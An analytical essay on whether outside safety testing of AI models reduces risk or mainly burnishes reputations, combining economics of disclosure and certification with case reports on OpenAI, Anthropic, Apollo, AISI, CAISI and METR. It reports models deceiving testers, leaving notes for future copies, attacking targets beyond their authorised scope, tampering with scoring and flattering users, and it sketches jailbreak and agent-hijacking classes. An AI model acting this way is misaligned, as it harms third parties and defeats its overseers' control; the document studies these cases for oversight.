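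The assumption that safe models always pass matters less for a clean report. If reviewers wrongly failed 10% of safe models, the chance that a model with a clean report is unsafe would rise only from 2.4% to 2.7%. But eight of the 26 failed models would be safe, so a company that disputes a bad report may be right.

All these figures change if a company can hire several reviewers and publish only the report it likes. With three reviewers who each independently catch 30% of unsafe models, about 97% of unsafe models will get at least one clean report. A reader who sees only that report should put the risk at 19.6%, almost where it started. Even if each of the three catches 90%, the risk is about 6%, compared with 2% for a single reviewer. Reviewers who use the same methods tend to miss the same flaws, so hiring several of them would help the company less than in these examples. *Frontier AI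 Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

### Why silence should count against a company

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples, who may keep quiet about the number but can't lie. If he writes "at least six" on a box, a sensible buyer concludes it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he writes nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Grossman concluded that even a monopolist with a poor product would disclose its quality, because buyers would otherwise assume something worse. In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman with several pieces of data about his product discloses everything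 relevant for the same reason.

By this reasoning, if a company has test results and doesn't publish them, readers should assume the results are bad. A vague claim is hardly better than silence. Grossman's example is a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because nobody knows what "best" means. Likewise, nobody can check a claim of "rigorous external testing" without knowing what "rigorous" means.

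Sellers in real markets often stay silent anyway. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list the reasons for this among the main theoretical questions in their review of the field. The argument for full disclosure requires that disclosing cost nothing and that buyers be able to check what the seller tells them. As Milgrom points out, buyers must also be able to detect when he is withholding something, which means verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know".

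Confidentiality agreements undermine that last condition. If reviewers can't reveal that a review took place, nobody outside can distinguish a company with a bad report from one with no report. Even if the public knows about the review, the company can explain, perhaps truthfully, that it keeps all reports private to protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers.

When confidentiality is normal, companies with bad results can hide among the rest. In the earlier example of 100 models, 20 of them unsafe, if reviewers catch 90% of the unsafe ones and every company is reviewed and free to publish, 82 companies publish clean reports and 18 stay silent, all with unsafe models. If half the companies instead sign agreements that keep every result confidential, and they have the same share of unsafe models as the rest, their 50 models (10 unsafe) join the silent group whatever the reviewers found.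 The other half adds nine models that failed review. The silent group then has 59 models, of which 19, or 32%, are unsafe. If nine in ten companies signed such agreements, the figure would be just under 22%, barely above the original 20%.

Firms can have other innocent reasons for staying silent. Work by the economist V. Joseph Hotz shows that a firm with a good product may hide its quality, even when disclosure is free, if better-informed customers would push competing firms into a price war.

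Companies can also mislead by publishing selectively. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he knows how many pieces there are and assumes that the unreported ones are no better than the worst he has seen. Readers of a system card often don't know how many tests were run. Ten good results are much weaker evidence if the reviewers ran 200 tests than if they ran ten. A company could let readers infer much of what the buyer can by announcing each review before it starts, with the reviewer's name, the number of tests and a publication date. Readers could then also learn something if the company published nothing by that date.

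### Reviewers whom the company pays

When buyers are suspicious of sellers who disclose nothing, even a certificate that reveals nothing can be worth buying. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard. In a simplified example, products are worth anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless. The certifier gives the same certificate to every product. Buyers will pay 50, the average value, for a certified product, so every seller will pay the certifier almost 50 to avoid getting nothing. The certifier ends up with nearly all the money buyers spend, without telling them anything about the products.

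Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. It is encouraging that AI companies can choose among several evaluators, but this also lets them look for a lenient one. Competition is more likely to help if outsiders can see which evaluators a company hired and how demanding each one is.

Partial disclosure is common outside AI. *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper on product labels, observes that voluntary labels tend to give only a broad grade, while mandatory labels tend to be exact. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use and cost. Pass-or-fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact test results confidential. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler) likewise finds that a profit-seeking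 certifier discloses only part of what it knows, and that a regulator seeking the most transparency would choose a different design.

A reviewer who depends on the company's money may go easy on it without lying, by choosing a narrower test, softening a finding or giving the company the benefit of the doubt. An unpaid reviewer who wants access to the next model may feel similar pressure. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

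Concern for reputation can also make a reviewer stricter. In economists' models of credit ratings, an agency that investors regard as talented may issue unfavourable ratings more often to protect its reputation, although competition weakens this effect. This incentive depends on someone discovering the reviewer's mistakes, which is harder with a confidential review of a rare danger than with a rating of a bond that defaults.

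Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each large AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. A reviewer's next fee would then no longer depend on his findings. Economists have tested the effects of that dependence in an experiment on auditors' pay. The fund alone would not give reviewers better access or a right to publish. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of reviews that use private information. Some of these authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know these arrangements firsthand, but their employers could also gain from greater demand for audits.

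### When formal review and daily work drift apart

Signalling models describe companies that calculate what a review will gain them. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain how an organisation can end up with an empty review without anyone planning it. They distinguish an organisation's formal structure, such as its departments, policies and procedures, from its daily work. Organisations adopt procedures that society considers proper, and gain legitimacy and resources from them whether or not they work. If a procedure conflicts with the daily work, the organisation can keep it on paper while people carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

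Decoupling is easiest where outsiders struggle to judge results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Inspection becomes a ceremony, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees accept credentials at face value. The safety of an AI model is at least as hard to judge as the quality of a school. A system card that gives the number of outside testers and the hours they worked, but not what they found or what the company changed, would fit this pattern.

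An AI company could decouple outside review from its release decisions by putting one team in charge of the testers and another in charge of the release date, with no rule connecting the two. Everyone might be sincere, with the testers working hard and the safety team writing a careful summary, and the product team could still release the model on the date it chose months earlier.

Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes how such practices become more entrenched as more organisations adopt them. If every large AI company publishes a section on external testing, the section is therefore weak evidence about any one of them. But Meyer and Rowan's argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often decoupling happens.

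### How a signal can itself reduce risk

If a company announces that outsiders will test every major model before release, breaking that promise would hurt it, because dropping the tests when a rival is about to launch first would attract attention. The harm depends on how precise the promise was. A promise to give a named evaluator the final model three weeks before release is easy to check, while "We work with external experts" commits the company to almost nothing.

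A written report also creates a record for regulators and courts. If a reviewer warns in March that a filter fails in Swahili, and a criminal exploits the flaw in June, investigators can ask what the company did in between. Managers who expect that question have a reason to fix the filter promptly, but also a reason to avoid the warning by negotiating a scope that leaves out Swahili.

Outside findings can also strengthen the position of cautious staff. An engineer who has twice failed to persuade her managers to delay a release may be more persuasive with an independent report to cite. Meyer and Rowan describe a related effect, in which people who take part in an organisation's ceremonies commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", so the confidence the ceremonies create need not be fraudulent.

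The certification literature also offers some support. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), a certifier gives buyers better information, so sellers have more reason to provide good quality, though they still provide less than they would if buyers knew everything. That incentive depends on the certificate revealing something about quality to buyers. A confidential report to a cautious engineer, however, can lead to a safer model even if the public never hears of it.

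### Observations that favour one hypothesis over the other

Evidence helps show whether a programme reduces risk or mainly improves a reputation only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. A press release praising outside testers is about equally likely in both. But suppose programmes that reduce risk publish unfavourable findings 60% of the time, and programmes that mainly improve reputations do so 20% of the time. A reader who started with even odds should then take a published unfavourable finding to mean a 75% chance that the programme reduces risk.

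Several favourable observations make a stronger case than one, but a reader shouldn't count each at full weight. A company that publishes bad news is probably also more willing to have its fixes checked, so if it does both, the checks add less evidence than they would alone.

| Observation | If review reduces risk | If review mainly improves reputation | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does review precede the decision? | Reviewers report while the company can still change the model or its release plans | Reviewers start late or report after the company has decided | Late findings may still improve the next model |
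| Can it delay the decision? | Serious findings lead to a delay or a restricted release | The release date stays the same whatever reviewers find | A model without serious flaws also comes out on time |
| Does it report unfavourable findings? | The company or reviewer publishes them, with the number of tests | Summaries give headcounts, hours and good results | Security can justify withholding details for a time |
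| Does it check fixes? | Reviewers attack the model again after the repair | The company announces a repair that no outsider checks | Some repairs work without a second check |
| Does it continue without publicity? | The company keeps paying for reviews that bring it little attention, and acts on them | Reviews cluster around big launches and stop when attention fades | Big launches may carry the most risk, and outsiders may never hear of quiet reviews |

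## Case reports in which outside testers changed a model

AI companies have published several accounts of outside testers finding a fault that the company then fixed. How much such an account proves depends on who tested the model, what access they had, whether the company's staff already knew about the fault, what the company changed, and whether anyone tested the fix. It also depends on who reports the case, and nearly all of these reports come from the companies themselves.

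### OpenAI's image and voice models

The earliest cases come from OpenAI's white paper. Before the launch of DALL-E 2 in 2022, outside testers got sexually explicit pictures past its filters by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. With DALL-E 3 the following year, testers found gaps in the protections against misleading pictures, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write automated tests based on their prompts.

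In 2024, testers talking to GPT-4o noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, an ability that would be useful for fraud. OpenAI used the testers' data to build safeguards and tests that detect when the model departs from its preset voices. It also reused the recordings, which covered many accents, to check how well the model worked for different speakers.

These are short, favourable accounts by OpenAI staff. They don't establish whether the company's staff had already noticed the faults, or whether the testers attacked the repaired versions. In the DALL-E 2 case, at least, OpenAI made the repair before release, so it could protect every user.

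### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for problems its own assessment might miss. Apollo received an early snapshot of the model, saved before training finished. It tested the snapshot in situations where deception or sabotage would help the model reach a goal set by the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

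Apollo found that the snapshot deceived people strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception under questioning. In some runs the snapshot tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed, and it did not consider the snapshot capable of catastrophic harm while scheming. It still advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally."

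Anthropic's staff had already seen much the same behaviour. They attributed most of it to a broader tendency of the snapshot to obey harmful system prompts far too readily. When a prompt told early snapshots to help sell sham medical products through an advice app, they complied almost every time. While investigating, the staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They doubted that this was the sole cause and made several changes to the training. Anthropic reports that the final model very rarely follows such prompts, and that its compliance in the sham-medicine tests fell back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models.

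Apollo's tests were deliberately harsh. In most of the system prompts, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and it never told the model to be an ordinary helpful and honest assistant. Some scenarios had implausible names such as "SocialMedia Co." Anthropic pointed this out but still called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous model, highly concerning.

Nobody repeated Apollo's tests on the final model. Anthropic judged from similar scenarios in its own automated audits that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called it strange to receive such advice and then not hire Apollo again for the final evaluation. Repeating the tests might have revealed subtler faults that the obvious one had hidden. When a model deceives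 people because a prompt pushes it to, testers can't easily tell whether it would also deceive them for other reasons.

Since Anthropic's staff knew about the problem, the company would probably have fixed most of it without Apollo. Apollo added a comparison with the other companies' models it had tested, and perhaps some urgency. It also gave the public a warning in an outsider's words. Fortune (2025) covered the warning and noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing model cards.

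Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an unfavourable finding, but the finding concerned a version that customers would never use, and Anthropic said it had since fixed the fault. A company gives up much less by publishing such a finding than by publishing a warning about the model it is selling.

### The institutes' reports on OpenAI's products

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the British and American government institutes had found in their products. The clearest case is ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and read a user's connected files. OpenAI released it on 17 July 2025 (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

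The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system fitted together. It then attacked the released version and found two security flaws. The testers at first thought other protections would stop an attacker from using the flaws, but they got past those protections by adding a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following someone else's instructions. They used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with this work. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

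According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI reported the flaws immediately and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI calls the flaws novel, so its staff presumably hadn't known about them. The document does not mention a second round of attacks on the fixed product.

This is good evidence that outsiders can find a serious flaw that insiders missed, but the flaw was already in a public product when they found it. If all the work took place in July, as OpenAI's dating suggests, customers had been exposed for up to two weeks. It is harder to say how much harm the repair prevented. Building the attack took specialists in both AI and conventional computer security, so OpenAI's staff were less likely to have found the flaw soon on their own, but criminals were also less likely to find it.

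AISI, the British institute, instead ran repeated rounds of testing over several months. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards against biological misuse that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off selected protections so that AISI could test the others separately.

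AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing parts of the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and training some classifiers further. One group of faults let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation, which OpenAI fixed by changing the product's configuration. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI attacked the strengthened versions as they arrived. OpenAI gives no repair times for these faults, so the repair time of one business day applies only to CAISI's discovery.

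OpenAI reports that AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak now required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. OpenAI gives no figures for this trend, but other researchers have measured jailbreak resistance over time in experiments.

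The work with AISI has features one would expect of a programme that reduces risk. Testing began before release, and AISI tested the safeguards again after OpenAI repaired them. But the count of a dozen faults may exaggerate the danger to the public, as OpenAI's own description implies. AISI could read the monitors' reasoning and could not be banned during the tests, so it found some faults that an ordinary criminal would have struggled to find.

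VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities. But FAR.AI criticised the design for relying heavily on monitoring while the agent reasons and uses tools, since an attacker who defeated the monitoring might compromise the whole system. Addressing that kind of criticism may require a company to rebuild the product, whereas it can repair a particular flaw in a day. VentureBeat credits the outside testing as a whole with changes to large parts of the product's architecture.

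### The institutes' reports on Anthropic's classifiers

Both institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. They attacked several versions on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment and continued afterwards. Anthropic gave them models at every level of protection, a description of the safeguards and a list of known weaknesses. They could see the classifiers' scores while they worked, so they could tell whether an attack was getting closer to working.

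Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five discoveries, given here in general terms.

| What the institutes found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| False assurances in a prompt could get it past early classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak could disguise a whole harmful exchange | Restructured the safeguards to deal with that class of attack |
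| Requests in cipher or with altered characters could escape detection | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Harmful text could pass through in harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted changes to the filters |
| An automated system could develop a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards |

The restructuring is the most informative response in the table. Patching the single jailbreak would have taken less work and sounded almost as good in an announcement, so a company that cared only about the announcement would have had little reason to do more.

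Anthropic doesn't say when each fault was found or fixed, so readers can't tell which ones it fixed before customers could use the models. It also doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the fixes. The institutes continued to receive its latest systems, so they could test the fixes, but Anthropic doesn't report how well the fixed versions resisted attack.

Both governments confirmed the companies' accounts, but only in outline. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* praises the access AISI received and refers readers to the company posts for details. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, does the same but also credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" (NIST, 2025). These statements have some value, because an institute would probably object if a company claimed a fix it hadn't made. But neither gives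 an independent description of what happened, and both institutes rely on the companies' goodwill for access to the next model.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. Some of the models' usual external safeguards were turned off. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal tests on Anthropic's models in the same way.

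ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reports that both companies' reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were more susceptible. It is unclear how much of this either company's staff already knew.

The public was already using all the models in the exercise, so the tests came too late to change their release. OpenAI says GPT-5, which it has launched since, shows substantial improvements in areas such as sycophancy. But GPT-5 came out in August, only weeks after the tests, so most of its training had probably finished by the time Anthropic's results could have influenced it. Even if the improvements are as large as OpenAI says, they are weak evidence that Anthropic's testing changed the model.

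PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* quotes Anthropic's hope that the exercise would help "establish production-ready best practices". Changing a particular model wasn't the main aim. Exchanging tests is a sensible way to develop such practices, because each company sees its models tested with methods its own staff didn't design. As a competitor, each company has a reason to search hard for faults, but it also has a reason to report them gently, because its own models are about to be tested in the same way.

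### AISI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company had rated "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. AISI had tested the model, and the system card OpenAI published with it includes AISI's findings.

AISI built a new test after other models had carried out supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other programs depend on. AISI's *Incident Report* had also disclosed that some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of AISI's own routine cyber evaluations.

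In the test, Astra received a difficult hacking exercise that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, but other language models were simulating everything that Astra's tools returned, so it could not reach anything real. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Sometimes it first invented identities and made useful contributions to a simulated project so that the developers would trust it. It often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead when it received only automated replies.

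OpenAI's own staff had tested for similar behaviour and got a different result. They planted a tempting target next to some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and measured how often a model attacked it instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, mounted a substantial attack 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. The staff also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and automated monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI therefore knew that Astra sometimes exceeded its permissions, but its closest equivalent to AISI's test had produced no failures.

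OpenAI had warned that its result of zero didn't prove Astra would respect limits elsewhere, and AISI's result shows that the warning was justified. The two tests aren't directly comparable, though, and AISI was cautious about its own result. Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are simulated, the 12% is much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real project. But AISI notes that other companies' models had caused security incidents after wrongly describing parts of a real environment as simulated. AISI was still running experiments on this question when the card appeared.

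Other outside results for Astra were less surprising to OpenAI or less conclusive. AISI found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read. The problems Astra gets right half the time take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for those Sol gets right half the time. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion from its own tests and said near the top of the card that Astra was harder to monitor. AISI ran out of time for tests in which Astra works as an agent.

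Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. Because of this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way.

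When OpenAI describes AISI's supply-chain test in the card, it does not link the finding to any change. It did add monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which might catch a real supply-chain attack, but it credits that monitoring to its experience of using Astra inside the company. It introduced other strict controls after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July during an evaluation. None of this establishes that AISI's finding changed Astra before release. AISI published its own post on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch, and reported that Astra carries out supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models.

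OpenAI based the cyber rating largely on its own work. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but did not see it defeat any fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra more time, and it broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours while they supervised but did not advise it. That version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It also defeated a hardened operating system. After this investigation, OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the critical level and needed safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

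### Which cases companies publish

The Astra system card opens with an overview in which OpenAI describes the model as better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". AISI's contrary result appears much further down. The overview also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor. The launch announcement was more selective, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI reported in the announcement that Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, but left out the independent findings, including AISI's figure of 12% for Astra. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks and so benefits when people worry about them, but anyone can check its complaint against the card.

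Companies also choose which testing campaigns to write about. Suppose they run 100 campaigns, and 30 lead to a valuable repair. They publish detailed accounts of 24 of those 30, but of only seven of the other 70. Then 24 of the 31 published accounts, or 77%, describe a valuable repair, although the true success rate is 30%. Even if every account were accurate, readers would believe that outside testing works more than twice as often as it does.

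The published cases prove that outsiders can find faults that insiders missed, and that companies sometimes repair them quickly. They don't show how often this happens. There may be more useful repairs than the published cases suggest, because companies keep some secret for good security reasons. But the proportion of campaigns that succeed is probably lower than those cases suggest.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI until after its launch and gave access only to selected American organisations. A year earlier, Anthropic had credited AISI with materially improving its security. AISI may still find faults in Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic can no longer fix them before release.

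Even a complete record of every campaign would not show what would have happened to the same release without outside testers. The best available substitute is to look at what the company's own staff had already found. This reduces the credit Apollo deserves for the repairs to Claude Opus 4 and increases the credit CAISI deserves for the repairs to ChatGPT Agent.

Companies have even less reason to publicise a warning they overruled than a testing campaign that found nothing. Overruled warnings tend to become public through the testers, journalists or an accident.

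## Case reports in which outside testing failed, came too late or caused harm

Some accounts of failed testing rely on anonymous sources, who may bear a grudge, and the companies they accuse defend themselves. Readers can't conclude much from either side's account alone.

### Testing squeezed before a launch

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, on a date its leaders had set. That July, three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. The tests took one week, and the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said in the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted.

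OpenAI disputed part of this. A member of the team responsible for the tests agreed that the schedule was "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

The team had also agreed on a fallback plan with the company's leaders in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The tests could therefore have changed which model the public received, which gave them more influence than the story of the party suggests. But the plan protected the launch date, so it would have worked much less well for a puzzling result that took another two weeks to understand than for a clearly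 alarming one. The team warned the internal group that reviews risk ratings that it would have little time to analyse the results.

Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and nothing in the article suggests that it was dangerous. OpenAI did not publish the details until 8 August, about three months after the launch, in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024).

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported similar complaints about OpenAI. Its eight sources, all staff or third-party testers, said they now had "just days" for evaluations that used to take months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 had received six months of testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the change "reckless".

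The newspaper also found that OpenAI had run one demanding misuse test only on older, weaker models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The test involves giving a model extra training on specialised material to see how dangerous someone could make it. A former employee criticised OpenAI for testing intermediate checkpoints instead of the finished models. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

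Part of the drop from six months may reflect real efficiency from automation, since OpenAI probably had far fewer stored tests to rerun when it was testing GPT-4. But stored tests can't replace a person who has time to learn how an unfamiliar model behaves.

### What METR could not rule out about o3

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, days after the Financial Times story. According to OpenAI's system card, METR had spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gives the period as three weeks, which matches the system card if OpenAI counted working days.

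TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it tested o3 in "a relatively short time." METR also used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and expected that more effort would produce higher scores. It estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability. Given those caveats, the estimate is closer to a minimum, and any error probably understates what o3 can do. METR had the same difficulty with o1-preview in 2024, when it wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound" what the model could do.

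In its 15 days, METR still found that o3 tried to cheat to get a better score in roughly 1% of all attempts. On one task, which asks for a faster program, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by interfering with the timer. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but OpenAI concedes in its summary that such behaviour might not show in the model's outputs. Reliable detection would probably require reading its internal reasoning. Later in 2025 OpenAI reported giving several outside organisations direct access to such reasoning, so the terms have improved for at least some testers.

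METR did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it wrote that testing a model's capabilities before deployment "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". More days of testing would have improved METR's estimate but would not have solved this problem. By the time a company has a finished model to test, it may have used earlier versions internally for months, and testers who start then can't see what happened during training.

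### A GPT-4 tester who went to the board

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and podcast host, joined OpenAI's red team for GPT-4 in 2022. The version he first tested would help with anything from diagnosing a skin condition to planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI later showed him a "safety" version, which he found almost the same. He asked people he trusted what to do, and they advised him to take his worries to OpenAI's board and not to go public.

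Meeting with a board member alarmed Labenz further. He recounts in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the board did not know about GPT-4's jailbreaks and had not even tried the model. He told the story in November 2023, after the board had dismissed Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and reinstated him.

By then Labenz had changed his mind about part of it, according to *Nathan Labenz on the final push for AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), which summarises his interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had first worried that OpenAI was paying too little attention to safety, but later found that it had made extensive efforts to address his concerns. He now considered its leaders among the most thoughtful in the industry.

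GPT-4 had six months of testing, so lack of time doesn't explain what went wrong here. Labenz couldn't see what OpenAI was doing with findings like his, and he took the weak safety version as a sign that it was doing little. The board could dismiss the chief executive but apparently hadn't seen the findings. This account is one man's recollection and doesn't establish what each director knew. Still, the same thing could happen in any programme where findings go only to the team that asked for them. A tester who sees so little of the company can easily raise a false alarm or miss a real danger.

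### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users much more, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

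Before the launch, some of OpenAI's own expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes them as "internal experts", experienced model designers who spend time talking to each new model. OpenAI used outside red teamers for its most advanced models and for products that brought new risks. It expected this update to be fairly subtle, so outsiders probably never tested it.

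OpenAI released the update because its automated test results looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the automated tests it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the "biggest miss" was putting the test results and user feedback ahead of the testers' judgment. OpenAI conceded that launching had been "the wrong call".

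The decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. The testers had not explicitly named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But the user trial was a poor check on their impression because it shared a bias with the training. People tend to like flattery, so a trial that measures what users like will favor a flattering model. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and it believes they contributed to the fault.

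OpenAI promised that from then on problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the metrics looked good. Before that, an outsider who thought a model seemed "slightly off" would probably have had an even harder time getting a hearing. The form that OpenAI's red teamers fill in has no obvious place to record that impression.

### Tests that reached real organisations

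To find out whether a model can hack, evaluators have to let it try, often with some of its safeguards turned off. If the test environment isn't fully isolated, the test can harm people who never agreed to take part.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached real organisations and said it had stopped testing them on cybersecurity problems. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) traces the breaches to misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Three models were involved, and a malicious software package from one of them, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the remedy as halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

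AISI had a similar accident, in which agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute has no product to launch, so commercial haste can't fully explain such failures. Having an independent body run the test doesn't prevent them either.

A mistake in the design of a hacking test can do more damage when the test is more realistic. Stopping the tests prevents further accidents, but the company then learns less about what its models can do. Simulating the internet, as AISI later did for GPT-6 Astra, keeps real targets out of reach but leaves doubt about how a model would treat them.

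The owners of the 15 systems didn't choose to have them breached, though a few breaches may be a small harm compared with the benefit of learning that a model could break into thousands of systems. An accurate estimate of how much risk a testing programme removes has to subtract the harm that the testing causes, which company accounts of successful red teaming leave out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

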